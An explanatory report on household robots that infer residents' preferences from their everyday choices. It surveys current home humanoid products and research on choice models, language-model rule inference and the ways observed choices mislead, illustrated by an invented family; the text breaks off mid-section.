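# Household robots that learn preferences from observed choices, and the risks of misreading what people want

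## Robots in the home and what they can learn from watching people choose

A household assistance robot does physical chores in a home where people live, such as picking things up, carrying them, wiping, folding and putting away. Robot vacuum cleaners have been in homes for more than twenty years, but they steer around a household's belongings rather than handling them. Newer robots have arms and hands, and many are humanoids, whose roughly human shape suits ordinary doors, drawers and worktops.

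A household robot needs to know what the people in the house want done with their things. They can give it instructions for each chore, or it can watch their everyday choices and estimate their preferences. Economists call the second approach revealed preference, and roboticists have worked on versions of it since about 2000. The estimate can easily be wrong, because people often choose out of habit or because nothing better was available, and a robot that guesses wrong physically acts on its guess around people and their belongings.

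### What households can buy, and what they can only watch

The best-known home humanoid is NEO, made by 1X, a company with Norwegian roots and a factory in California. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it on 28 October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. A $200 deposit reserved one (Oitzman, 2025, *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*). Customers reserved 10,000 robots, the whole first year's production, in five days. Six months later, in 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), chief executive Bernt Børnich told them that some would get their robot that year and some later. The robots then leaving the factory went first to 1X's own staff, for development and testing in homes. On 3 November 2026, Koetsier (2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*) still called NEO "upcoming".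 Børnich had yet to fulfil his promise to put it in homes that year, and most buyers were still waiting.

It is also unclear how much NEO will do by itself. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with an early one and saw it load forks into a dishwasher, wipe a table, fold a sweater and fetch water from the fridge. A 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot remotely for all of these tasks, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. 1X openly offers this kind of remote control, called teleoperation, to owners. An owner books a time for a chore that NEO has not learned, an operator does it through the robot, and the recording becomes training data. The company has not specified which functions will work without such help at launch, according to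 OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

The Chinese company GigaAI unveiled the SeeLight S1, a wheeled humanoid, on 20 May 2026. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, reported in June that the first 100 had entered household testing. However, the scene they describe took place in a model apartment in Wuhan, where one robot served bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes while another folded clothes from the dryer. The robots had trained there for less than a month. Accounts differ on where the 100 robots were going. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial*, described a plan to lend them to ordinary households. eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* reported that they were going to employee housing near industrial zones, with free trials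 in Wuhan homes to follow in the first half of 2027. GigaAI's Zhu Zheng, who runs the SeeLight brand, told Shen and Du that real households would join in the third quarter of 2026. Most likely, employees came first. The S1 is not yet on sale. GigaAI expects it in shops in June 2027 at about $15,000, according to Humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*.

Some households already pay for robot cleaning by the visit. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began sending humanoids to clean homes in late July 2026. Min (2026), in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home for €26*, reported that after about a month they had cleaned more than 50 apartments, at $30 an hour for each robot. By early December the service covered Los Angeles as well as the Bay Area, though Tau still selects its customers from a waitlist. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive,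 concedes that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a remote operator decides when to let the robot work by itself and when to steer it, according to Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*. Gatsby, another San Francisco firm, charges a flat $150 per cleaning, which IoT M2M Council's *Gatsby first humanoid residential cleaning in US* compares with $150 to $300 for a traditional service. In Beijing, the platform 58.com and the robot maker X Square send a robot along with a human cleaner. Lin Meiqiong, one of these cleaners, says in Euronews' *China tests AI robot cleaners in homes* (2026) that the robot makes the work slightly easier but still needs close human help.

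Ken Goldberg, who teaches engineering at Berkeley and has worked in robotics for 40 years, told ABC7 News that even this is "too early". He considers wiping counters and cleaning underneath things very difficult for robots, and warned that a prerecorded video can hide a change of speed or a person behind the scenes. Shen and Du report that people who had tried robot housekeeping complained that a robot took more than five minutes to tidy four books and over ten to fold one garment, and spilled water as it gripped a mug.

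Laboratories are further ahead in autonomy, though not in speed. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) let a general-purpose AI model, GPT Astra, direct a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen it had not seen before. The robot first explored the room and stored what it saw. Later it gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons, and fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of view when the request came. One accompanying clip, which shows a hand lifting an object out of a drawer, plays at up to fourteen times real speed.

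### What people leave unsaid

In the HomeBody demonstration, a person mentions having forgotten their medicine and asks the robot to get it, without saying which medicine or where it is. The robot works out both from its memory of the room, which is enough when the kitchen holds one medicine and one person is asking. If a grandfather and a child both kept tablets in the same drawer, the robot could know where the medicine is and still not know whose tablets to bring.

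Most domestic instructions have gaps. NEO's owners can give it a list of chores and a time for each, but an entry such as "organize the shelves" does not specify whether the tall glasses go at the back, or whether the cracked bowl is rubbish or a keepsake. People leave out these details because they have lived with them for so long that they no longer notice them, and many wishes only come to mind once somebody has gone against them.

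Asking about everything in advance does not work either. Suppose three people use a kitchen with sixty objects, and each has different habits on school days and at weekends. The robot would have to ask 360 questions about where things belong, and more about food, noise and the time of day.

A robot can learn from watching people choose without any extra effort from the household. People already make hundreds of small choices a day, including choices about things they wouldn't think to put into words. A choice can also show how strong a preference is. If someone crosses the room for a different cup, the cup matters to them at least enough to justify the walk, which a polite answer to a question might not reveal. These benefits depend on the robot interpreting the choice correctly.

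### Ana, Luis and Teo

The examples below use an invented household and robot. Ana lives with her father Luis, who is 74, and her son Teo, who is 8. Their robot grips and carries reliably, unlike the machines described above, so the only remaining question is what it should do.

| Term | Meaning | In this household |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | What a person would rather have, as distinct from what they happened to do | Luis would rather have the radio low at breakfast, even on mornings when he puts up with it loud. |
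| Intent | What a person is trying to bring about at this moment, which may differ from their standing preference | Ana likes a clear worktop, but today she is leaving the flour out to bake with Teo after school. |
| Observed choice | Something the robot saw a person do when, as far as the robot knows, they could have done otherwise | Teo takes the red bowl while the blue one stands clean beside it. |
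| Utility | A number for how much a person values an outcome, which lets the robot compare options | For Ana, vacuuming at ten scores 6 and vacuuming at seven scores 1 (illustrative numbers). |
| Choice model | The robot's assumption about how preferences produce choices, including how often people choose against their own preference | The robot assumes that Teo takes his favourite cereal four mornings in five and another box on the fifth (illustrative). |

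A camera can record only what people do, so the robot has to infer their preferences from their choices. Its choice model, which describes how reliably people pick what they like best, determines how much one choice changes its estimate. Say Teo, who has eaten muesli all month, takes cornflakes today. If the robot expects him to pick something other than his favourite one morning in five, the cornflakes barely change its estimate. If it assumes that he always takes what he likes best, it must conclude that muesli is no longer his favourite, and it will leave the muesli in the cupboard tomorrow.

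Misreading intent is a different kind of error. A robot that clears away Ana's flour is right about her preference but has missed what she is doing today.

### One morning

Suppose a household robot has watched Luis make tea for ten mornings. On nine of them, he took a blue mug from a low hook, while a large white mug stood on the top shelf. The robot treats these as nine choices of blue over white and infers that Luis prefers the blue mug. On the eleventh morning, before he comes down, it sets the blue mug beside the kettle. This is a proactive action, which the robot takes without being asked, based on a preference it has inferred.

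Luis comes in and tells the robot that he would much rather have the white mug, which has a handle wide enough for his fingers, but he can no longer raise his arm to its shelf. The robot brings the white mug down and hangs it on the low hook.

The robot counted correctly but wrongly assumed that Luis could have taken either mug. Only one was within his reach, so the nine mornings contained almost no information about which he liked. Luis needed only one sentence to correct the robot, which could interpret it narrowly or broadly. Storing only "Luis prefers the white mug" would fix its mistake about the mug, while storing "Luis cannot reach the top shelf" would also lead it to recheck everything it thought it had learned from his choice of plates and tea.

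Half an hour later the robot is tidying around the breakfast table. Three times in the past week it saw Ana move Luis's walking stick from the back of his kitchen chair to the hall stand, and it has inferred that the household likes the stick kept in the hall. Ana had moved it so she could mop the kitchen floor while Luis was in his armchair. She brought it back each time, but the robot didn't see her do it because it was charging once and upstairs twice. Now Luis is sitting on that chair with his tea, and the robot carries the stick to the hall. Luis finishes, pushes himself up and reaches behind him, where the stick has hung for years. He may fall if Ana has left to take Teo to school and isn't there to catch his arm.

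The two errands look much alike to the robot. In each, it moves a household object to where somebody seems to like it, based on a repeated act whose reason it did not know. Three observations are fewer than nine, but more of them would not have helped much, since Ana mops every week. The cases differ in how much harm a wrong guess does and when the mistake comes to light. Luis could object to the mug before pouring any tea, but he would not discover that the stick was missing until he was already on his feet without it.

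The University of New Hampshire reports that its researchers are testing a dementia-care robot in homes. One family needed an alert because the husband, who is recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tries to get out of bed at night. Tau limits some of the risks in homes by barring its robots from any task that involves medication and requiring an adult to stay home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. But Tau's robots do clear light clutter, and these rules would not stop them from clearing away a walking stick.

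### How much of this today's products do

When companies advertise robots that learn, they mostly mean robots that learn skills, such as folding a towel. A robot can be excellent at folding towels without having learned Ana's preference, which is to have hers folded in thirds because the shelf is narrow.

Jang and colleagues write that NEO remembers earlier conversations, adapts its responses, and learns unfamiliar chores while a 1X operator guides it. Owners can also demonstrate a task with a headset and controllers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Such a demonstration differs from an observed choice because the owner is deliberately teaching, whereas Luis was only making tea. In January, 1X (2026) added a "World Model", software that uses video to turn a request into movements, even with objects new to the robot.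 These features all help with a task that somebody has named. The launch announcement does not mention working out from Ana's choices how she would like a task done when she has not said.

Tau goes further, claiming that its humanoids can adapt to individual spaces and preferences. Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that the press report behind this claim did not evaluate it independently. A more basic problem is that while a person steers the robot, that person may be the one adapting. An operator who sees shoes lined up in pairs by the door will probably put a stray shoe with its partner, and the customer cannot tell whether the software would have done the same.

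The New Hampshire robot is closer to what a household with someone like Luis needs, and it is deliberately tailored to each family. It reminds one participant to go for a walk with his wife when the temperature rises above 65 degrees Fahrenheit, a personal wish carried out by a rule set up for that household. Such a rule is easy to inspect, but it doesn't solve the problem of unsaid wishes because it covers only what somebody thought to mention.

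At the end of 2026, inferring preferences from observed choices is still laboratory work when it involves an explicit choice model and a measure of how confident the robot should be. Researchers can control which options a volunteer has, and in simulation they can also set the true preference and check whether the robot finds it. They can do neither in someone's kitchen. For now, a remote operator can at least recognise that a walking stick hangs on a chair for a reason. Each task that 1X or Tau hands over to software removes some of that human judgement, and the software will need its own way to tell what the people in the house want.

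## Turning observed choices into an estimate of what someone prefers

A household robot's camera records events, such as Ana putting a mug on the open shelf at 7.40. To infer Ana's preferences from such events, the robot's designers must decide what counts as evidence and how much each piece should change the estimate. Researchers have mostly used two methods. One assigns a number to each outcome and updates the numbers using probability theory. The other uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn a few examples into a rule in plain words, such as "mugs go on the open shelf".

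### What a robot can record

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where people put objects | Ana wants the mugs near the kettle. | She may have used the nearest free surface. |
| Daily routines | Luis wants hot water soon after seven. | The school run may dictate the time. |
| Demonstrations | Ana wants her towels in thirds. | The robot must work out which details of her movements matter. |
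| A person's own actions in shared work | Ana, cooking beside the robot, wants the onions ready before the pan is hot. | She may not want the robot to do everything as she does it. |
| Corrections | The robot's last action was wrong, and often what would have been right. | The correction may apply to one mug or to everything on a high shelf. |
| The state of a room | Somebody takes the trouble to keep the walking stick on Luis's chair. | The robot doesn't know who, or why. |

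Apart from the demonstrations and corrections, nobody produced this evidence for the robot's benefit, and some of it has little to do with preference.

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier systems that learn how objects move around a home over the day, and others that infer who owns an object from who carries it. A robot with the first kind of system could fill the kettle before Luis comes down, having predicted what he does without learning whether he likes it. That is enough for filling a kettle, but not for deciding what to do on a day when his routine breaks down.

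A robot can also use a less obvious source, the state of a room, without seeing anyone act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually lived in a room for some time before a robot arrives, and have already arranged it to suit themselves. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and doesn't think to mention the vase on the shortest path. Alice has been walking around the room herself, and would probably have knocked the vase over by now if she did not care about it. Since the vase is still whole, the robot can infer that she wants it intact, and go around it.

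*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes an algorithm that infers what a person, Alice, wants from the state of a room when the robot arrives. The algorithm starts with a guess at her preferences, simulates how someone with those preferences would have behaved before the robot came, and calculates how likely the room was to end up as the robot found it. It then adjusts the guess to make the room's actual state as likely as possible. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that the evidence comes from effort. Somebody has to pick apples to fill a basket, so a full basket is evidence that Alice wants apples. A dusty vase is not evidence that she likes it dusty, because it would gather dust whatever she wanted.

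This kind of reasoning could have protected Luis's walking stick. The robot never saw Ana bring the stick back from the hall, but each time it next looked, the stick was on his chair again. Somebody had carried it back three times, which took as much effort as Ana's three trips out. A robot that took the state of the kitchen into account would have had good reason to leave the stick alone.

Shah and colleagues tested this algorithm in very simple simulations, where the robot had an exact model of how the world behaves and the researchers had listed in advance everything that might matter to Alice. Even there, the algorithm missed or misread some of her preferences. In one test the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot could break a crystal bowl on top of a wardrobe for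 the same reason. In another test, Alice had used up a battery to keep a toy train running. The algorithm inferred both that she wanted a working train and that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain the missing battery. It also will not infer from a messy room that Alice would like it tidy.

### From choices to probabilities

Suppose the robot has watched Ana put four mugs on the open shelf and one in the cupboard. Does she prefer the shelf?

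Bayesian inference is the standard way to answer such a question. It begins with a set of hypotheses and a starting probability for each. It then asks how likely the observations would be if each hypothesis were true, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made them likely. To keep the arithmetic short, say there are only two hypotheses, and they start out equally likely. Either the shelf is worth one unit of utility more to Ana than the cupboard, or the cupboard is worth one unit more than the shelf. (All the numbers about Ana's mugs are illustrative.)

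To work out how likely the five observations are under each hypothesis, the robot needs a choice model. In the usual one, the probability that a person picks an option grows exponentially with the option's utility multiplied by a consistency parameter, β (beta):

P(shelf) = e^(β × utility of shelf) ÷ [e^(β × utility of shelf) + e^(β × utility of cupboard)]

Researchers often call this model Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same form for the energies of particles. It assumes that people usually choose what they like better, and make more mistakes when they like the options almost equally. They choose at random if β is zero, and almost always take the better option if β is very large, even when the difference is small.

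With β at 1, someone who values the shelf by one unit more than the cupboard puts a mug on the shelf 73% of the time, and someone who values the cupboard by one unit more does so 27% of the time. Each mug on the shelf is therefore 2.72 times as likely if Ana prefers the shelf. The mug in the cupboard is 2.72 times as likely if she prefers the cupboard, so it cancels out one of the four on the shelf. The remaining three give odds of 2.72 × 2.72 × 2.72, or about 20 to 1, that Ana prefers the shelf, a probability of 95.3%.

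If the robot assumes a β of 3 instead, each mug multiplies the odds by 20 rather than 2.72. The robot's final odds are about 8,100 to 1, a probability of 99.99%.

| β | How often a person with a one-unit preference for the shelf uses it | How sure the robot is, after five mugs, that Ana prefers the shelf | Predicted chance that her next mug goes on the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
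| 0.5 | 62% | 81.8% | 58% |
| 1 | 73% | 95.3% | 71% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% | 95% |

The robot saw the same five mugs in every row, so whether it is unsure or almost certain depends entirely on how consistent its designers assumed Ana to be.

The starting probabilities matter too. Suppose the designers know that nine in ten households keep their mugs in a cupboard, so the robot starts with a 10% probability that Ana prefers the shelf. With β at 1, the five mugs raise that to 69%, which seems reasonable. With β at 3, they raise it to 99.9%, so a high β lets a handful of observations outweigh almost any prior information. The formula also needs the correct choice set, meaning the options that were open to Ana. If the cupboard was full when she put away the four mugs, they should not count.

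The robot can to some extent learn β from Ana's behaviour instead of relying on an assumed value. It can check the predictions in the last column of the table against her choices. If Ana goes on using the shelf four times in five, then after 20 mugs her record is about 15 times as likely with a β of 1 as with a β of 3, provided that the difference in utility stays at one unit.

The formula only uses β multiplied by the difference in utility, so a β of 3 with a difference of a third of a unit makes the same predictions as a β of 1 with a difference of one unit. Ana may have a mild preference that she follows reliably, or a strong one that she often goes against because she is busy. A robot deciding how much trouble to take over a mug needs to know which is true, but it can't find out by watching her put away more mugs. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) attributes a more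 general result to Armstrong and Mindermann, that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from observation alone, without making normative assumptions. Even someone who perversely chose the place she liked less four times in five would leave the same record as Ana. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that people mostly try to get what they want, and a robot has to make the same assumption.

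### Learning from people as they work

Most preferences are more complicated than a choice between a shelf and a cupboard, so the usual approach is to describe each option by a list of features and give each feature a weight. An option's utility is the weighted sum of its features. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to learn from people's own actions as they made pizzas with a robot arm. The arm fetched the ingredients and the person put them on the pizza. Of the eight weights that described what the person wanted, six concerned order, such as whether the cheese should go on before the sauce, and two concerned how many ingredients should be on the worktop at once.

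Whenever the person did something, the robot treated it as a choice of that action over everything else the person could have done. The person could also press one button to approve of the robot's last action and another to disapprove. The robot took approval to mean that its action was better than all the alternatives, and disapproval to mean only that some alternative would have been better, so it learned little from disapproval when there were many alternatives.

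To learn from actions in this way, the robot must assume that the same weights guide what people do and what they want from the robot. That seems safe enough for cheese and sauce, but it may not hold at home. Ana carries a pan of hot soup past Teo most evenings, yet she might be horrified to see the robot do the same.

Candon and colleagues first ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each. They had set the true weights themselves, so they could measure the error in the robot's estimate. The average error was 0.15 when the robot used both actions and buttons, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. They then gave the robot a wrong β for the person's actions. This generally increased the error, especially when the simulated person had a β of 1 and the robot assumed 10. A robot making that mistake in Ana's kitchen would treat four mugs out of five as proof of what she prefers.

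Next, 21 volunteers each made three pizzas with a real robot. The volunteers picked their preferences from a set beforehand, so the researchers again had a right answer to compare the robot's estimates with. The researchers estimated a separate β for each person from a practice pizza.

With real people the errors were much larger, at 0.85 with actions and buttons together, 0.91 with actions alone and 1.01 with buttons alone. The overall difference between the three was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A more practical measure is the share of the robot's actions that would have differed from the best ones. This was 33% with actions alone, 36% with both and 47% with buttons alone.

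These results suggest that a person's ordinary actions are at least as useful to a robot as deliberate button presses, although 21 people, most of them students, are not enough to be sure. They also show how much a simulation can overstate a method's performance. Some of the gap between 0.15 and 0.85 probably arose because the volunteers made three pizzas instead of ten, but the simulated people also chose by the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, which real people don't do. The researchers could estimate β from a practice pizza because they knew what each volunteer was trying to do. A household robot has no such practice round and has to work out what the person is trying to do.

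### Borrowing other people's preferences

A newly arrived robot has not yet observed any choices, but it can start from what other people prefer. In 2015, Abdo and colleagues described a shelf-organising robot that used collaborative filtering, the technique film services use to make recommendations. If people who keep rice next to pasta also tend to keep flour nearby, a robot that finds Ana's rice next to her pasta can guess that she would want the flour nearby too.

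Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home*, pooled preferences from 84 people who had lived with Amazon's Astro robot for at least two weeks. Each person marked up a plan of their home with good and bad places for the robot to wait. The researchers trained a model on these plans to score any spot from 0 to 1 according to the layout around it. The model did significantly better than an earlier method that only tried to keep robots out of walking paths. These preferences were stated rather than inferred from choices, but a model like this could still give a robot reasonable starting probabilities in a home it has never seen. The robot would then need to observe the household to learn where the residents' preferences differ from other people's.

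### Letting a language model write the rule

A language model also contains information about other people's habits, because it was trained on a vast amount of text that describes where people tend to keep things and in what order they do their chores. In 2023, Wu and colleagues used this knowledge in a robot called TidyBot. A person gave a few examples of where particular things belonged, a language model summarised them as a general rule, and the robot applied the rule to objects the person had not mentioned.

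TidyBot's users supplied the examples on purpose, but Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*, tested whether AI models could work out a rule from watching someone behave. Their benchmark, a standard set of test problems, has 290 preferences and 50 simulated interiors. Seventy-five preferences concern a single action, such as filling a glass halfway. Another 135 concern options, mainly where things go, such as keeping fruit in the fridge. The last 80 concern order, such as washing things before cooking. In each of 5,000 problems, the model typically gets three recordings of someone acting on a preference in different rooms with different objects. It then gets a vague instruction in a new room and must plan how to carry it out the way that person would like.

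The researchers scored each plan by counting the actions they would have to add, remove or replace to correct it. On the problems about options, a correct plan had about 16 actions on average. When the model GPT-4V planned directly from video, its plans needed about 16 changes, so correcting them was no better than starting again. Its plans needed about 8 changes when it had to name the preference before planning, and about 1 when the researchers gave it the preference. This suggests that GPT-4V could plan well enough but often failed to identify what the person wanted.

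*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark. In its two-step procedure, InTU, the model writes down the preference it has inferred and then plans from what it has written. Some models received video, while others received logs that listed every action correctly. The table shows how often two of the strongest models identified the right preference.

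| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video | GPT-5.5, from action logs |
|---|---|---|
| Options, after three recordings | 63% | 92% |
| Options, with no recordings | 32% | 82% |
| Order, after three recordings | 52% | 78% |
| Order, with no recordings | 14% | 19% |

GPT-5.5's high score on options comes mostly from common sense. It got 82% right without having seen the person, because most people in the benchmark keep things where one would expect. The three recordings added only ten percentage points, but these matter more than their size suggests, because a household robot watches people to learn where they depart from common sense. For order, where general knowledge helps much less, the recordings raised GPT-5.5's score from 19% to 78%.

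Gemini did much worse from video. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of turning images into a description of what someone did, though the two columns also compare different models. Gemini's column is the more realistic one, because a robot in a kitchen has a camera and no perfect log. Gemini also had trouble applying what it had learned in one room to another. For preferences about order, it was right 68% of the time when the test used the same room and objects as the recordings, and 52% when it didn't.

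Writing the preference down improved the plans. For options, Gemini's plans needed 8.7 changes when it planned directly from the recordings and 4.3 when it stated the preference first. Models that had to infer the preference silently and output only a plan also improved substantially, so much of the benefit came from having to think about preferences. Stating the preference helped further, most of all with order. After watching someone wash fruit before cutting it, Gemini often left out the washing if it planned directly. It was much more likely to include the washing if it had first written that the person goes to the sink before using the knife.

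A written rule can still be wrong or too broad. One simulated person liked to put fruit on the bed. Llama 3, a small model, correctly put the grapes and the banana there, but it also put a pencil there.

The benchmark is also easier than a home in ways that favour this method. A rule-following program acted out every recording according to its assigned preference, so no choice went against that preference, as Ana's may have when her fifth mug went in the cupboard although she may well prefer the shelf. The researchers also selected recordings that showed the relevant preference. After a month in Ana's kitchen, a robot would have to find the right three minutes itself in hundreds of hours of video.

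A language model can also learn a household's preferences through training, which stores them in the model's parameters rather than in text people can read. In *LLM-Personalize*, Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 direct a simulated robot that explored a house and put misplaced objects where they belonged. They first trained the model on examples of correct tidying. Then they had it make its own plans and trained it again on the ones that had put something in the right place.

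Han and colleagues measured success as the net number of objects put right, as a share of those out of place at the start, so a robot that moves objects out of their correct places can score below zero. In four simulated houses, the untrained model scored between −30% and −4% on new tasks, leaving the houses less tidy than before. After two rounds of practice it scored between 20% and 43%. This took 30 training tasks for each house, five attempts at each practice task, and a record of the correct places, which human annotators provided rather than a resident. In one house, the model did worse on new tasks after the practice than before it (20% against 26%). The improvement over the untrained model is large, but a robot that puts right fewer than half of the misplaced objects is not much help, and a family is unlikely to grade its attempts for weeks to get that far.

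Some facts about a household are nearly impossible to learn by watching, such as which of two identical cups belongs to whom. Hu and colleagues built EgoAsk to ask users about such facts. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot, and when they drink from a cup, the system might ask what they usually drink from it. A language model turns the answer into a short statement. If the user replies that they only use this cup for water, the system records a link between this person, this cup and water, including the restriction "only". It also stores when and how it learned this.

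Hu and colleagues had 18 volunteers tidy everyday objects in a laboratory made to look like a home. Eleven preferred EgoAsk to explaining things unprompted or answering questions afterwards. The study measured how burdensome the teaching was, but did not test whether the robot's help improved as a result. It is useful here mainly as an example of a written record that includes whose preference it is and when it applies, details that "mugs go on the open shelf" leaves out.

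### Weighing numbers against written rules

Written rules need less data from the household because the language model has already learned so much about other households. Three recordings were often enough, at least when the model had an accurate log. The numerical method made good progress with five mugs, but only because someone had already reduced the question to two places and a fixed difference in utility. With eight weights to learn, Candon and colleagues' robot still had a large error after three pizzas, even though the researchers had chosen the eight features for it. If Ana arranges her mugs by who gave them to her, a robot that only has features for size and colour cannot learn that. A language model could at least suggest it, if the robot has heard her mention who gave her what.

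Rules are also easier to inspect. Luis can read "mugs go on the top shelf" and object that he can't reach it, whereas a list of eight weights would mean nothing to him. But he can only object if he can see the rule, and one of Hu and colleagues' volunteers complained that the robot had said it would remember something without saying what. A readable rule can also mislead. Gemini's sentence about going to the sink before using the knife correctly describes what the person did but leaves out the purpose, which was to have clean fruit, so a robot that followed it literally would also go to the sink before slicing bread.

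The main weakness of a written rule is that it doesn't express uncertainty. "Mugs go on the open shelf" reads the same after five mugs as after five hundred. One could prompt the language model for a confidence level, but Xu and colleagues scored only whether the rule was right, so their results do not show whether those confidence levels would be well calibrated, meaning that rules rated 90% certain would be right about 90% of the time. A choice model does produce a probability. As the mugs showed, that probability is only as good as the assumed β, but β is at least a number that somebody can check and change.

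A single score may also not show how uncertain the robot is. Bryant and colleagues' model estimates the probabilities that a spot is bad, middling or good, then combines them into one score, counting bad as 0, middling as 0.5 and good as 1. A spot that is certain to be middling and a spot with an even chance of being good or bad therefore both score 0.5. A robot could safely wait in the first spot without asking anyone, but in the second it has a 50% chance of being in somebody's way, and it can't tell the two apart from the score. Designers who want the robot to act on its uncertainty have to keep the separate probabilities.

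A robot can combine the methods by having a language model propose rules and a choice model estimate how likely each one is. Suppose the one mug Ana put in the cupboard was the gold-rimmed one she keeps for visitors. A language model might suggest two rules, "mugs go on the open shelf" and "mugs go on the open shelf, except visitors' mugs, which go in the cupboard". Both explain the four everyday mugs equally well, but only the second explains the gold-rimmed one without assuming that Ana went against her own preference. If the rules start out equally likely and β is 1, the robot should give the second rule a probability of 73%, rising to 88% if she puts the gold-rimmed mug in the cupboard again.

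The designers would have to set those starting probabilities carefully. A language model can always generate an exception to fit one odd mug, and if every such rule starts out as likely as the simple one, the robot will soon adopt many exceptions that Ana has never thought of. If the simple rule starts out three times as likely, the two rules are about equally likely after the five mugs, and the robot has a good reason not to move the gold-rimmed mug yet.

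## When a choice does not show what the person wants

After watching Ana put four mugs on the open shelf and one in the cupboard, the robot was 95.3% sure that she prefers the shelf. Suppose the cupboard was full on three of the four shelf days. On those days Ana would have used the shelf whatever she preferred, so the three mugs are equally likely under both hypotheses and leave the odds unchanged. Only two choices carry any information, one mug on the shelf and one in the cupboard. They cancel out, and the robot's 95.3% falls to 50%. (As before, the numbers are illustrative.)

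The robot calculated correctly but used the wrong set of options. This is one form of misspecification, a mismatch between the robot's assumptions about people and how people behave. Watching for longer would have made the error worse. If the cupboard is usually full, then after watching Ana put away fifty mugs, the robot would be almost certain that she prefers the shelf, even though she had a real choice only a handful of times.

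### How an ordinary choice misleads

A robot can find out that a cupboard is full by opening it, but sometimes an option is available and the person just hasn't noticed it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

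Habit is harder to spot. Ana keeps the drinking glasses on the top shelf, where she needs a stool to reach them. She started doing this when Teo was two and broke things. He is eight now, and if somebody asked her, she would probably move them down. But she has put them up there every time the robot has watched, which looks like a strong preference. Using the stool makes the misreading worse, because the robot takes the extra effort as a sign of how much she values the top shelf.

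People also choose wrongly because they lack information. Luis washes his cardigans on the hot cotton programme because he mistakenly believes the other programmes don't spin. He wants clean cardigans that still fit, but a robot that copies his choice of programme will shrink them too.

Some choices make sense only for a few days. Ana keeps the kitchen window shut while workmen dig up the road outside. A robot that arrived that week might go on shutting the window for months.

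At breakfast, Luis takes the burnt slice of toast so that Teo can have the good one. His choice reflects a preference about what Teo gets. A robot that interprets it as a preference for burnt toast will serve Luis burnt toast when he is eating alone.

Finally, some choices are lapses that the person later regrets. Ana eats biscuits around eleven at night, and most mornings she wishes she hadn't. After twenty such nights, the robot might start setting the biscuits out for her at a quarter to eleven. This isn't obviously a mistake, since Ana does want the biscuits at eleven. Somebody has to decide whether her preference is what she wants at night or what she wishes the next morning, because more footage of her choices won't settle the question.

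### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which scores outcomes much as utility does, and a planner, which turns those scores into actions and contains all the person's biases. The robot observes only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour whatever the scores are.

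At least three absurd accounts of Ana therefore fit her behaviour perfectly. She may have no preferences and simply happen to move as she does. She may be fully rational and value exactly what she does at the moment she does it. Or she may be fully perverse, always choosing to do what she hates. More observation cannot rule these out, because the proof already assumes that the robot can predict everything she will do.

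Armstrong and Mindermann argue that picking the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The absurd accounts are among the simplest because they contain little beyond a description of the behaviour, whereas a sensible account must also specify how things like tiredness and habit affect Ana. Reversing both her preferences and her planner in any sensible account also produces another account that is about as simple. The argument that sensible accounts are more complex is informal, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible", but the basic impossibility result doesn't depend on it.

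People still judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A robot's builder has to supply these assumptions. For example, the builder might assume that what Ana says about the biscuits at breakfast counts for more than what she does at eleven at night.

Asking Ana what she wants does not entirely avoid the problem, because her answer is behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Believing her answer is still an assumption, though most of us would find it more reasonable than inferring what she wants from the biscuits.

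### Which wrong assumptions a robot can tolerate

Any choice model the builder adopts will be wrong in some cases. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors matter for a robot that has unlimited observations and uses the exponential choice model with β.

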